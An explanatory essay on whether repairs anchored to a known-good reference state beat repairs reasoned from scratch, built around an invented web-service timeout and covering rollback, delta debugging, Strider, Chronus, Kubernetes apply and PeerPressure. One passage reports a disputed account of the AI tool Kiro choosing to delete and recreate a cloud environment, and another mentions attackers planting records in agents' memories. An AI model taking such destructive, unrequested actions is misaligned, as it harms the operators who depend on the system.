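# Should agents prefer repairs anchored to a reference state over repairs reasoned from scratch?

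## The question and a running example

An agent, whether a person or a program, can choose a fix for a broken system in two ways. For an anchored repair, it finds a state in which the system, or another like it, worked, compares the broken system with that state, and undoes the difference that matters. For a repair from scratch, it reasons from the symptoms and an understanding of the system, without such a state for reference. Engineers do both, often within the same hour. Whether to prefer anchored repairs is now a practical question for AI systems as well as for people. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an AI agent that diagnoses failures in the company's running services and, for minor incidents, carries out the fix without waiting for human approval.

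In this invented example, a shop runs a web service that answers customers by looking things up in a database. The service worked on Monday, but on Thursday many requests time out, meaning the customer's browser stops waiting before it gets an answer. Four things differ between the two days.

- A library, a piece of shared code on which the service depends, has had a security update.
- The limit on how many database connections the service may hold open at once has gone from 500 to 50.
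- The service writes its logs to a new path.
- Customers have a new route, an address at which they can return goods online, and the code behind it calls functions that only the updated library has.

The fault is in the connection limit, where an engineer dropped a zero. Suppose 400 requests arrive every second and each holds a connection for a fifth of a second. The service then has 400 × 0.2 = 80 connections in use at any moment, well below the old limit of 500. The new limit of 50 lets through at most 50 / 0.2 = 250 requests a second, so the queue grows by 150 every second until the wait is longer than the browsers allow. The agent that has to repair the service starts with only the complaint about timeouts and, if it looks, a record of Monday.

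### Three repairs

| | Restore the limit alone | Restore all of Monday's state | Add a retry-and-cache layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | stop | stop | stop while the cache is full |
| Connection limit | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Security update | stays | goes | stays |
| Log path | new | old | new |
| Returns route | works | goes | works |

Restoring the limit alone removes the fault and keeps the rest of the week's work, but the agent has to know which of the four differences matters. It also doesn't explain why the number changed. Here the change was a mistake, but a database administrator might have lowered the limit on purpose to leave connections free for another service. In that case, the repair would undo a change that a colleague wanted.

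Restoring everything spares the agent the diagnosis, which matters when customers are waiting. But it removes the returns route and reopens a security hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed change to the code): returning to the last version known to work can also remove bug fixes and security patches that arrived after it. Nobody has found the dropped zero either, so an engineer who reinstalls Thursday's release next week to get the security update back will bring back the limit of 50. And if the monitoring tools now read only the new log path, nobody sees the logs in the meantime.

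The third repair does not use Monday as a reference. The agent reasons that requests time out because the database answers too slowly, and writes a new layer in front of it. The layer keeps copies of recent answers (a cache) and resends requests that get no reply (a retry). If nine answers in ten come from the cache, only 40 of the 400 requests a second reach the database, and the timeouts stop. The service could now handle 250 / 0.1 = 2,500 requests a second, the same number that 500 connections would allow without a cache. This repair and the first one look the same on a graph of traffic and errors.

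They differ when the cache empties, say after a restart. All 400 requests then compete for connections that can carry 250. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives almost the same arithmetic, in which a database that can handle 300 requests a second can serve 3,000 behind a cache with a 90% hit rate, and a cache failure can then overwhelm it. Huang and colleagues studied metastable failures, which are overloads that persist after their trigger has gone, and found that retries sustained more than half of the incidents. They selected only incidents in which the overload persisted, so the figure doesn't show how often a retry layer leads to such a failure.

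*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows the mechanism in a small simulation of a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it stayed overloaded, even though new traffic was only half of what it could handle.

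### The terms

An agent here is any person or thing that repairs a system from outside it, such as an engineer, a script or an AI model. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes the same distinction: maintenance, which includes repair, involves an external agent, while fault tolerance is a system's ability to cope with its own faults. A failure is a departure from correct service, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" behind it.

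Their notion of a system's total state includes computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition. Most people mean less than this when they talk about putting a system back to how it was on Monday, because restoring all the stored information would erase every order customers have placed since then. In the example, Monday's state means only the software and its settings.

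Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, defines repair as transforming a program's unacceptable behaviour into acceptable behaviour according to a specification. The specification can be a formal document, a set of tests or just a user's remark that the output is wrong. If the specification is "requests do not time out", all three repairs succeed. Monperrus also separates the bug oracle, which detects the original failure, from the regression oracle, which checks that the repair has not introduced a new one. A test of the returns route would catch the damage from restoring everything. The usual tests would probably miss the reopened security hole, and they would miss the limit of 50 while the cache stayed full.

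A side effect is anything a repair changes beyond the failure itself. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) allows for positive and neutral side effects as well as harmful ones. The cache has a positive one, since most pages now load faster than they did on Monday.

A reference state is a state of the system, or of a similar one, that serves as the standard for a repair. Monday's state is known-good because people saw the service work that day, under that day's traffic. The difference set consists of all the ways the broken system differs from the reference.

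Zeller (1999) formalizes this situation in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* Let C be the set of all changes since the program worked. A configuration is any subset of C, applied to the old version. Testing a configuration returns pass, fail or unresolved. Yesterday's program gives test(∅) = pass, and today's gives test(C) = fail. A set of changes is failure-inducing if no configuration containing it passes, and it is minimal if none of its proper subsets fails.

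The shop has four changes and so 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Four of these include the returns route without the library it depends on, and their outcome is unresolved if the service cannot start without it. Of the other twelve, the six with the lower limit fail and the six without it pass, so the minimal failure-inducing set is the lower limit alone. A test for timeouts cannot distinguish between the six that pass. They include Monday's configuration and Thursday's with the old limit, which keeps the most of what people have done since Monday.

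Both anchored repairs in the example are among the sixteen configurations. The retry-and-cache layer is not, because neither Monday's system nor Thursday's contained it. (This is an inference from Zeller's definitions; he does not compare the two kinds of repair.) A repair from scratch can also produce one of the sixteen. An agent that knows nothing about Monday might see that all 50 connections were busy, calculate that the service needs about 80, and raise the limit to 500. The system would end in the same state as after the first repair, but the agent would be relying on a calculation that 500 should work rather than an observation that it did.

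### Two senses of "from scratch"

"From scratch" can describe the reasoning, when an agent works out a new fix, or the building, when it discards the system and creates it again. The shop's engineers could delete their servers and make new ones from the written definition that produced Monday's. They would be rebuilding from scratch, but their reasoning would be anchored because the definition has worked before. A one-line patch that an agent invents under pressure leaves nearly everything in place, but it is reasoned from scratch, and nobody has ever seen the result run.

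Reports of accidents can blur the difference between rebuilding a system and reasoning out a repair from scratch. In February 2026 The Decoder, a news site, relayed a *Financial Times* story about a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the story, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes the story. It says that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, that the disruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. If the newspaper's version is right, the incident is evidence about the risks of rebuilding and of giving an agent permission to do it. It would be evidence about the risks of reasoning from scratch only if Kiro had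 no proven definition to rebuild from.

### What "prefer" can mean

"Agents should prefer anchored repairs" may mean that agents should always make anchored repairs, that they should do so by default, or only that they should look for a reference state before changing anything. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for the last gives little support to the first.

A small change to the example shows why agents should not always prefer anchored repairs. Suppose the security update had caused the timeouts. Every anchored repair that ended them would also remove the update and reopen the security hole, so the shop would need a new fix. For such situations, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend what they call AI-assisted fix-forward, in which a model writes and deploys a targeted patch and the other recent changes stay in place. An agent that always had to use anchored repairs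 would also have no repair to offer for a system that had never worked.

Hilton (2017) takes the default position in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, which describes the practice at Google. When a new release looks faulty, the team rolls it back before investigating. He argues that a patch written in a hurry may miss the problem or make it worse, and that even a patch that works takes the service further from a known-good state. He allows for exceptions, such as when the new release also changed the database layout, because rolling back may leave the old program running on a layout that nobody has tested it with. Avižienis and colleagues mention a similar order for automatic recovery, in which a system may try rollback first and, if the error persists, rollforward, which moves the system to a new state without the error.

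Hilton cites experience ("any number of times") without counts, and only for failures that follow a release, where the previous version is recent and readily available. How far the default extends to other failures is a separate question. One argument for the default is speed. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* points out that a team with only problem-specific remedies cannot help its users until it understands the problem in detail, while a full rollback doesn't require that understanding.

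The weakest claim, that an agent should look first, has the broadest support. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* says a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, such as a configuration change or a shift in the type of load, and recommends recent changes as a productive place to start. According to Google Cloud, changes cause most problems in production systems. An agent can look without committing to anything it finds. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, a proposal from September 2026, sketches an investigation of stalled data transfers in which the agents may retrieve an earlier incident and its reviewed procedure, but use them to form hypotheses about the present failure, not to diagnose it.

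A search for a recent change to undo may also find nothing. *Effective Troubleshooting* describes a customer's application whose response times rose nearly tenfold on a Saturday, when nobody was changing the application or the platform it ran on. Comparison still helped, because other applications on the platform were running normally, which made the platform a less likely cause. Searching also takes time, and Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should get the system working as well as it can, for instance by sending traffic to a healthy cluster, before they look for causes.

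### Fields that have worked on parts of the question

Several research communities have worked on parts of this question, though they seldom phrase it this way. Dependability engineering supplied the vocabulary of faults and recovery. Zeller's delta debugging finds the harmful change by testing combinations. Other research deals with wrong settings, and *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) traces its methods over two decades: most studies before 2009 used statistics, while program analysis and machine learning have become more popular in recent years. Work on automatic repair mostly involves generating new fixes and testing them. *Astragalus* (2026), a system for computer networks, ranks the parts of a configuration by how suspicious they are, edits one, checks whether the network now has fewer errors, and repeats the process.

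AI safety researchers use reference states to discourage agents from needlessly changing their surroundings while doing a task. They penalise an agent for departures from a baseline. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), this is often the situation that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. In the shop example, that baseline is a service that still times out. Another possible baseline is the agent's starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports that using this baseline also penalises the agent for irreversible changes it did not cause, and can lead it to interfere with them.

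## What makes a state a reference

An agent can compare a broken system with any earlier state, including a bad one. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several meanings of "baseline", including the hardware, software and databases of a system at a given point in time, and a version that somebody has formally approved. A record of the shop's service on Thursday, when requests were timing out, fits the first meaning but would be useless as a standard for a repair, because nobody wants to return the service to that state.

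The agent may still have good reason to keep such a record. If it saves Thursday's settings before changing any of them, it has a checkpoint with a connection limit of 50. If the repair makes things worse, the agent can go back to the checkpoint, though the timeouts will return. *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure* (Wang, Platt and colleagues, 2004) describes a tool that needs the same kind of record. The tool compares a faulty Windows PC statistically with many others, replaces one suspicious setting at a time and asks the user whether the fault has gone. If it hasn't, the tool has to roll the change back, which returns the PC to its earlier, faulty state.

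Windows can hold several saved sets of start-up settings, all stored in the same kind of numbered folder. winreg-kb's *Current control set* lists the separate pointers that give each set its role, including one to the set that failed to start and one to the last known good set. A set becomes a reference when a person or program attaches a judgement to it.

### The parts of "known-good"

Microsoft's *LastKnownGood* defines the last known good set as one that "started the system successfully". By default, according to Microsoft's *ReportBootOk*, the Windows logon program declares a start successful once at least one user has logged on. An administrator can have another program decide instead. O'Reilly's *Implementing Last Known Good Configuration* reasons that if the system started and could authenticate a user, the settings in the registry (the Windows settings database) must have been good.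 But the check covers only starting and logging on, so a PC that passes it may still be unable to print. Restoring the set changes only the registry, so it won't bring back a deleted file.

"Known-good" is therefore short for a longer statement, which has to specify what worked, when, under what load and inputs, and who checked. For the shop, it might be that the service answered customers' lookups in time on Monday, at 400 requests a second, judging by the lack of complaints. Each part limits what the agent can conclude. At 3,000 requests a second the service would need 600 connections, so Monday's limit of 500 would fail too. Monday provides no evidence about returns, because the route for them did not exist then. Customers notice timeouts but not security holes, so the lack of complaints is no evidence that the old library was secure.

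The length of an observation matters as well as its date. Brooker (2022), writing about gradual releases, says engineers must let enough time pass between steps, measured in hours, requests or both, and must have monitoring that would show trouble. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 at random, a thousand requests have a 90% chance of passing without showing it, but 30,000 have only a 5% chance. The shop receives that many in 75 seconds. This calculation assumes that ordinary requests can trigger the fault. A fault triggered only by an order placed on 29 February may go unseen through three years of heavy traffic.

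As for the date, *Testable System Administration*, an essay on keeping computers in their intended state, asks how long after a measurement one can still be certain of the result. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an October 2025 failure in which a check became outdated before the program that made it had finished its work. The programs involved install plans for a database service's network addresses, and each checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the one in place. One program's check was correct when made, but the program was delayed so long that another installed a much newer plan in the meantime, which the late program then overwrote. The other program's clean-up deleted the old plan, leaving the service with no addresses.

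### Five kinds of reference

An agent can take its reference from the system's own past, another system, a majority of other systems, a written description, or a record of a similar repair. These sources differ in the evidence behind them and in how that evidence goes out of date.

**An earlier snapshot** records the same system at a time when it worked. Its advantage is that it includes whatever is peculiar to that system. The snapshot doesn't change, but the data and the other programs around the system do. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle to rolling back is a change of protocol, meaning the agreed form in which programs store or exchange data. Suppose version 1 of a program reads and writes data in the XML format, version 2 can also read the JSON format, and version 3 writes JSON. The program can safely go back from version 3 to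 version 2, but not to version 1, which can't read what version 3 has written. Version 1 stops being a usable reference as soon as version 3 stores its first JSON record. AWS tests for this by installing a new version on a realistic copy of the system and then removing it, with the old and new versions running side by side for part of the time.

**A healthy peer** is another system of the same kind that works now. In the shop it might be a second server that has not yet received Thursday's release. An engineer can observe it under today's conditions, but somebody has to establish that it is healthy. Wang and colleagues found this hard to automate and thought a user would have to confirm it. A peer can also look healthy because it has less load. If the second server has the faulty limit of 50 but receives only 100 requests a second, it needs only 20 connections and works normally. As people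 give peers different jobs and software over time, more of the differences between them have nothing to do with the fault.

An agent can use **the majority of peers** as a reference without having to establish that any one of them is healthy. Wang and colleagues assume that an application works on most machines, so the most common value of a setting is probably a good one. About half of the 87 PCs in their sample had suspected registry problems, but in a case of slow instant messaging, only eight had the faulty value. The assumption failed for a browser toolbar that only two machines in the sample had, both with the same fault.

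A majority is good evidence only if its members got their settings independently. Wang and colleagues say that when one automatic system manages many machines, the sample should exclude those managed by the same system as the faulty one. If Thursday's release went to all twenty of the shop's servers, all twenty have a limit of 50 because of that one release. Samples also go out of date. The 87 records were one-time snapshots that software upgrades would soon make obsolete. A majority can also be wrong because it hasn't been updated yet, as when only one machine has received a new security update.

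**A declared desired state** is a written description of how the system should be. The evidence for it is mainly that responsible people agreed to it. NIST's *baseline configuration* requires that they have formally reviewed the specifications and that later changes go through a control procedure. *Testable System Administration* compares the approach to a satellite navigator, where the driver enters the destination and the device works out a route from wherever the car is, so the starting state does not matter. But the described state may never have existed as a running system, and the essay warns that one must also know it is achievable. A description goes stale when people change what they want, or change the system, without updating the text. An agent that enforces the stale description will then undo work that people wanted.

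**A worked exemplar** is a record of a similar fault and its repair, such as a report of how the shop fixed timeouts last spring. The state after that repair can serve as a reference by analogy if the agent compares the present system with it. An agent that repeats the steps without making this comparison has not anchored its repair in the sense used here. The steps worked once, which is evidence for using them again only as far as the two cases are alike. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that keep records between tasks, describes how an agent can learn a procedure from one success and replay it where it no longer fits. The survey proposes that each record include its source and its scope, meaning the tasks, users and period for which it holds. For the timeout report, the scope would include last spring's traffic and software version.

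### Three-way comparison

When the shop's agent compares Monday with Thursday, it sees only an old value and a new one for both the connection limit and the log path. Those values don't show which change was a mistake and which was planned. An engineer might guess that 50 is a typo, but that guess comes from knowing about typos and databases.

A third state can distinguish some of these cases. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, has an "apply" command that updates a running object to match a file. The command uses the file's contents at the last apply (the last agreed state), the live settings (the present state) and the current file (the wanted state). The Kubernetes documentation describes the calculation as follows:

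1. Find the settings that were in the file last time and are missing from it now. Remove them from the live system.
2. Find the settings in the present file whose live values differ. Set the live values to those in the file.
3. Save the present file as the new record of what was last applied.

In the documentation's web server example, somebody applies a file, then changes the number of running copies directly on the live system, and later edits the file to raise the program's version and delete a waiting time.

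| Setting | Last applied | Live | File now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program version | 1.14.2 | 1.14.2 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.1 |
| Waiting time | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | absent | removed |
| Number of copies | absent | 2 | absent | stays at 2 |

Without the second column, the waiting time and the number of copies look alike, since both are in the live system but not in the file. A tool that compared only the live system and the file would have to remove both or keep both. The record of the last apply shows that somebody took the waiting time out of the file, while the number of copies was never in it.

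The shop also needs a wanted state. Suppose it keeps a list of approved changes, and this week's list contains the library update, the log path and the returns route. The wanted state is then Monday's state plus those three changes. The file in Thursday's release can't serve as the wanted state, because it contains the dropped zero.

| Setting | Monday | Thursday | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | old | updated | updated |
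| Connection limit | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Log path | old | new | new |
| Returns route | absent | present | present |

Only the limit differs from what people agreed to. If a database administrator had lowered it with approval, the wanted value would be 50 and the agent would leave it alone. If the administrator had lowered it without telling anyone, the row would look the same as it does now. So the third state shows whether a change was approved, but not whether it was intended or a fault. It shows even that only if the wanted state doesn't contain the same mistake.

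The agent also needs a rule about which state should prevail. *A Formal Investigation of Diff3* (Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, 2007) analyses a program that merges two people's edits to a text. Let O be the last version the two had in common, and A and B their present versions. A passage has changed only in A if O = B ≠ A, and there is a true conflict if all three differ. If Monday's state is O, Thursday's is A and the wanted state is B, then the connection limit has changed only in A. A merge program would treat that change as new work and copy the 50 into B. With the same classification, the "apply" command would set the live limit to 500, because it gives precedence to the file of wanted values. The paper is about merging, so its application to repair is an inference.

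For any setting the file contains, "apply" ignores the last applied value and uses the one in the file. An administrator who lowers the live limit by hand will lose the change at the next apply. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes a newer form of the command that offers some protection by recording which "manager" last set each field, and when. If another manager tries to apply a different value, the system rejects the request because it might undo a collaborator's change. The agent can then ask the collaborator, give up its claim to the field or force the change through. But the protection has gaps. The recorded manager is often just a tool, since the standard command-line program is recorded as "kubectl" whoever is typing. Kubernetes also advises automatic controllers to always force their changes through on the objects they own.

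### Hard cases

A snapshot can contain a defect that has not yet caused trouble. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on one such failure. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the program that checks customers' quotas and released it region by region. The faulty code never ran during the release because only a particular policy change would trigger it. On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, the data spread worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed repeatedly. ITPro reports that Spotify and Discord users were among those complaining of outages that day.

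Was the state of 11 June known-good? It was for the policies that existed then. A comparison with 11 June would turn up the new policy but not the defect, since both states have the defect. An agent could remove the policy and stop the crashes, and the next blank field would start them again. If the agent restored only the program to its version of 11 June, leaving the policies as they were, nothing would improve. A snapshot from before 29 May would be a reference without the defect, but it would also be older, with more differences to sort through. (These are inferences from the dates and the mechanism, and Google's engineers may have had other options.)

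Tampering is harder to detect, because a backup can keep its label and date while somebody alters the contents. People saw the service work on Monday, but that is no evidence for a file that has changed since. An engineer can guard against this by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of the backup on Monday and storing it where an intruder can't alter it. The fingerprint doesn't help if the intruder was already inside on Monday, because the backup is then an accurate copy of a compromised system. The service answered customers on time while someone else read their orders, and nobody had checked for an intruder. Ding and colleagues describe a similar danger in the memories of AI agents, where an attacker plants a record during an ordinary session and it takes effect long after the session ends.

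A system that has never worked has no good snapshot. If the same software runs properly elsewhere, the agent may be able to use that peer as a reference. Otherwise it may have only a declared desired state, which is a reference but not a known-good one. Suppose the shop's service had been slow from its first day, and the design document called for 50 connections. The service would match the document, because the mistake is in the document itself. The agent would have to calculate from the traffic that the service needs about 80 connections.

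The last case is a machine that somebody has deliberately made different. Suppose one of the shop's twenty servers uses a small spare database that can handle only 50 connections, so its administrator has set the limit to 50. The other nineteen have a limit of 500. Judged against the majority, this server is faulty, but raising its limit to 500 would overload its database. Wang and colleagues call such false alarms inevitable for heavily customised PCs. Reinstalling a standard software package can do the same damage because, according to *Testable System Administration*, package updates wipe out customisation. A snapshot of this server from a day when it worked would include the limit of 50, which makes it the better reference for this machine.

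## Finding a fault by comparison with a working case

The shop's agent has Monday's state as a reference and must find which of the four differences between Monday and Thursday caused the fault. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the logic for this in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every respect but one, and the phenomenon occurs in only one of them, then the respect in which they differ is the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause.

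The shop's timeouts come from the limit of 50 connections together with the traffic. At 200 requests a second, the service would need 40 connections and stay within the limit. Comparing the two days singles out the limit only because the traffic was the same on both.

Engineers rarely get two cases that differ in only one way. The shop's two states differ in four, and two office PCs can differ in tens of thousands of settings, so most of the work is narrowing down the differences. A tool can do this by tracking what the failing program uses, finding a working and a failing state with fewer differences between them, running experiments, or counting how many other machines share a setting.

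### Strider: watching what the failing program uses

Wang, Verbowski and colleagues (2003), in *STRIDER*, describe a tool for Windows XP, whose registry typically held about 200,000 entries. The user picks a time when the program still worked, and the tool then narrows down the suspects:

1. It compares the registry saved at that time with the present one and keeps the entries that differ. Windows XP saved a copy about once a day.
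2. The user repeats the action that fails, while the tool records every registry entry that the program reads.
3. The tool keeps only the entries that appear in both lists.
4. It sets aside entries that change all the time, such as timestamps, window positions and usage counts. The machine stayed healthy through many earlier changes to these, so the latest change is an unlikely culprit.
5. It ranks the rest by when the program read them, with the earliest first. A bad value can send a program down a different path, so later readings may only be consequences.

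The team tried this on ten failures that had troubled real users, reproducing them on PCs in daily use. When the saved registries were a week apart, the comparison typically cut 200,000 entries to about 2,000, and the recording cut those to fewer than 20. The true cause ranked first in six cases, second in two and third in one. In the tenth, where a browser with an office network setting failed on a home network, the cause ranked 14th.

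The comparison works this well because most settings rarely change. The team followed five PCs for about eleven weeks, and on four of them between 4.7% and 13.2% of the registry changed in that time. On the median day 302 entries changed, and only 29 of those remained after the noise filter. *SAIC* (2017) also uses this regularity, to recognise a program's configuration files by how slowly their contents change.

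Another healthy PC was a much poorer reference than the faulty PC's own past. Comparing the two machines removed only about two thirds of the entries. The recording still brought the number of entries below 100, and the cause ranked in the top ten in eight cases, but it ranked 33rd and 36th in the other two. Part of the gap arose because the tool's noise filter relied on how one researcher's PC had changed over time, and the rest because people install different programs.

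In the shop, a recording of one timed-out lookup would include the library, the connection limit and the log path, but not the returns route, which a lookup doesn't use. That leaves three possible causes, none of which changes often enough to count as noise. Strider doesn't test a possible cause by changing it, so a person would have to do that.

Each way of shrinking the list can throw out the real cause. Wang, Verbowski and colleagues met a case in which an email option shared its registry entries with constantly changing data, so the filter discarded the entries that held the cause. In another case, a separate pop-up blocker had broken a website, and a recording of the browser alone missed the blocker's setting. But recording more can push the cause down the list. In five cases the team recorded the program from its launch instead of only during the failing action, and the cause's rank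 went from 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2 to 3, 12, 1, 9 and 17.

### Chronus: searching for the moment of failure

Whitaker, Cox and Gribble (2004), in *Configuration Debugging as Search*, look for a working state and a failing state that are as close together in time as possible. Their tool, Chronus, records every write to a computer's disk, so it can recreate the disk as it was after any write. It starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a past state, runs a small test called a probe, and discards whatever the test changed. The probe only has to determine whether the system works, so nobody has to know why it fails.

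Chronus begins with a working state and a later failing one and tests the state halfway between them. If that state works, the break came later, and if it fails, the break came earlier, so each test halves the range. In one trial, a program put random typos into configuration files until the machine stopped accepting remote logins. The record contained 5,267 writes. After testing the two ends, Chronus needed 13 more tests to trace the break to write 4,920. Comparing the disk before and after that write showed that only one file had changed, the login service's key. At roughly 20 seconds a test, such a search takes about five minutes.

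The search runs on copies, so the agent can look for a reference without touching the live system. Whitaker and colleagues contrast this with Windows XP's restore feature, where the user must choose a date before knowing the cause and may undo good changes or bring back bad ones.

The halving works only if the system broke once. The researchers tested it on a web server whose history included several interruptions. An administrator changed the server's network address, later upgraded the server program, and finally caused the failure under investigation by entering a wrong setting for the user account that runs scripts. A probe that checked whether the server answered correctly could lead to the address change or the upgrade, because the server seemed to be down at those points too. A probe that looked for the current failure's error message found the wrong setting in one search. An agent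 that writes its own probes should therefore test for the specific symptom it was asked to fix, not just whether the system works.

Whitaker and colleagues judged that 15 of 24 problems in an FAQ about the Mozilla browser were repeatable and came from a change of state, which would make them candidates for such a search. A script could test seven of these, while the other eight needed a person to operate the browser or look at the screen. The researchers diagnosed only a few of the problems, and they say they lack the data on everyday configuration errors to make strong claims.

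One of the 15 problems may have no working past state. If a user installs a firewall that blocks the browser and then installs the browser, the browser has never worked on that machine. The researchers propose a probe that installs the browser in each past state and then tests it. The browser works in the states from before the firewall, so the search can find when the firewall was installed.

If the shop's engineers had released the four changes on separate days, two tests between Monday and Thursday would have been enough to identify the limit as the cause. But they put all four into one release. The search would show only that the fault began when the release was installed, leaving four possible causes, because a half-installed release usually can't run.

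The shop's probe also has to create traffic. A copy of the service has no customers, so a single test request gets a prompt answer even with a limit of 50. The probe must send more than 250 requests a second, long enough for the queue to build up. Otherwise every state passes, including Thursday's, and the search can't begin.

### Delta debugging: testing combinations of changes

Zeller's method can take apart a release that arrived all at once, because it builds versions that never existed and tests them. It looks for a minimal set of changes that causes the failure, and in its basic form it works like this:

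1. Split the changes into two halves.
2. Apply one half to the old version and test it. If the test fails, continue the search inside that half.
3. If it passes, test the other half in the same way.
4. If both halves pass, the failure needs something from each. Search each half while keeping all of the other half applied.
5. Stop when only one change is left to search.

If the agent happens to put the library and the limit in one half, the search takes three tests.

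| Changes applied to Monday's version | Result | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| library, limit | fail | splits this half |
| library | pass | tests the other change |
| limit | fail | stops, having found the cause |

A different split gives no clear result for one half, because the returns route can't work without the new library. If the other half passes, Zeller's extended algorithm has the agent keep that half applied and search the unclear one.

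| Changes applied to Monday's version | Result | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| library, log path | pass | tests the other half |
| limit, returns route | unresolved | keeps the library and log path, splits this half |
| library, log path, limit | fail | stops, having found the cause |

The rule is sound because the library and log path changes pass by themselves but all four changes together fail, so the other two must contribute to the failure. If neither half gives a clear result, the algorithm tries smaller groups, because a version with only a few changes is closer to one that is known to run.

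When a single change causes the failure and every combination of changes can run, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of changes. In the worst case, where every change is needed for the failure, the basic algorithm takes fewer than two tests per change. Zeller's table shows 14 tests for eight such changes, which have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

A minimal set is guaranteed only if adding more changes to a failing version never makes it pass, only one set of changes is responsible for the failure, and every combination gives a clear result. Thursday's release would have broken the first condition if it had also contained a cache in front of the database, because adding the cache to a failing version would have stopped the timeouts while the limit stayed at 50.

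Zeller's main trial of delta debugging concerned a fault in DDD, the graphical front end he maintained for the debugger GDB. After GDB's release 4.17, arguments that users typed into DDD no longer reached the program they were debugging. GDB had changed by 178,000 lines since the previous release, which his tool grouped into 8,721 separate changes. Building one version took 370 seconds on average, so testing each change individually would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 470 tests and 48 hours. Keeping together changes that were in the same directory or file, or that used the same names, reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours.

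The cause was a one-line change in GDB. Its developers had reworded a message from "Arguments to give program" to "Argument list to give program", and DDD could not parse the new wording. Nothing was wrong with the new message, which was better English than the old one. The comparison had found this change, and Zeller undid it to get his system working. That was a good immediate repair, but the lasting one came later, when DDD's developers adapted it to the new GDB. DDD had not changed, so it was not in the difference set.

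Zeller mentions an earlier tool at the computer maker Cray that applied changes in order until a test failed. Its purpose was to remove the harmful change so that colleagues could keep working, and the diagnosis came later. An agent can use delta debugging for the same purpose by temporarily undoing the changes it identifies.

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extended the method to any circumstance that affects a program. It defines a failure's cause as the difference between a run that works and one that fails, and a smaller difference is a better candidate. In one example, printing an 896-line web page crashed Mozilla. An algorithm that only cuts down the failing page reduced it to a single tag after 57 tests. A working case saves tests even when the failing case is already at hand. For one line of that page, cutting down took 26 tests, while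 moving a failing and a working version of the line towards each other took seven and ended with a difference of one character.

Delta debugging does not guarantee the smallest failing set of changes, because finding it for certain would require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n changes. It guarantees only that the failure disappears if any single remaining change is removed. Removing two at once might still leave a smaller set that fails. Software engineering students still learn the technique, for instance from the University of Washington's *Debugging and delta debugging*.

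### PeerPressure: counting how many machines agree

Strider needs a user to point to one healthy state. PeerPressure, the later tool from the same group at Microsoft, replaces that state with the majority of a sample of machines. (Helen Wang is first author of the PeerPressure work and Yi-Min Wang of the Strider paper, and each contributed to both.) PeerPressure starts from the registry entries that the failing program reads and gives each a score:

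P(S|V) = (N + cn) / (N + cnt + cm(t − 1))

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the event that the entry is "sick", meaning that it causes the fault. H is the event that it is healthy.
- V is the entry's value on the faulty machine, so P(S|V) is the probability that the entry is the cause, given that value.
- N is the number of samples. This is usually the number of machines, but for settings that belong to a user it is the number of users.
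- t is the number of suspect entries.
- c is the number of values the entry can take. Wang, Platt and colleagues (2003), in *PeerPressure*, count the different values in the sample, including "no entry", and add one for any value that the sample doesn't contain.
- m is the number of samples that have the value V.
- n is the weight of the starting assumption that all values are equally common. The researchers set it to 1.

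The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The score is A / (A + B), where A is the probability that a sick entry has the value V times the probability that the entry is sick, and B is the same product for a healthy entry. Wang and colleagues assume that exactly one of the t suspects is the cause and that each is equally likely beforehand, so P(S) = 1/t and P(H) = 1 − 1/t. They had no large collection of faults from which to learn what bad values look like, so they assume that a sick entry is equally likely to have any of the c possible values, which gives P(V|S) = 1/c. For a healthy entry, they take the share of samples with the value, m/N, and add n imaginary observations of every possible value, which gives P(V|H) = (m + n)/(N + cn). Without the imaginary observations, an entry whose value appeared in no sample would score 1, meaning that it was certainly sick. Substituting these terms into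 A / (A + B) and multiplying the top and bottom by ct(N + cn) gives the formula.

In one of their real cases, double-clicking a shortcut did nothing. The program read 105 entries. None of the 87 sample machines had the faulty machine's value for the entry that caused the fault. The table gives that entry's score and two others for comparison, all with N = 87, n = 1 and t = 105.

| Entry | c | m | Calculation | Score |
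|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on all peers, different here | 2 | 0 | 89 / 297 | 0.30 |
| Same on all peers, and here too | 2 | 87 | 89 / 18,393 | 0.005 |
| Varies widely, with a value here that no peer has | 65 | 0 | 152 / 6,912 | 0.02 |

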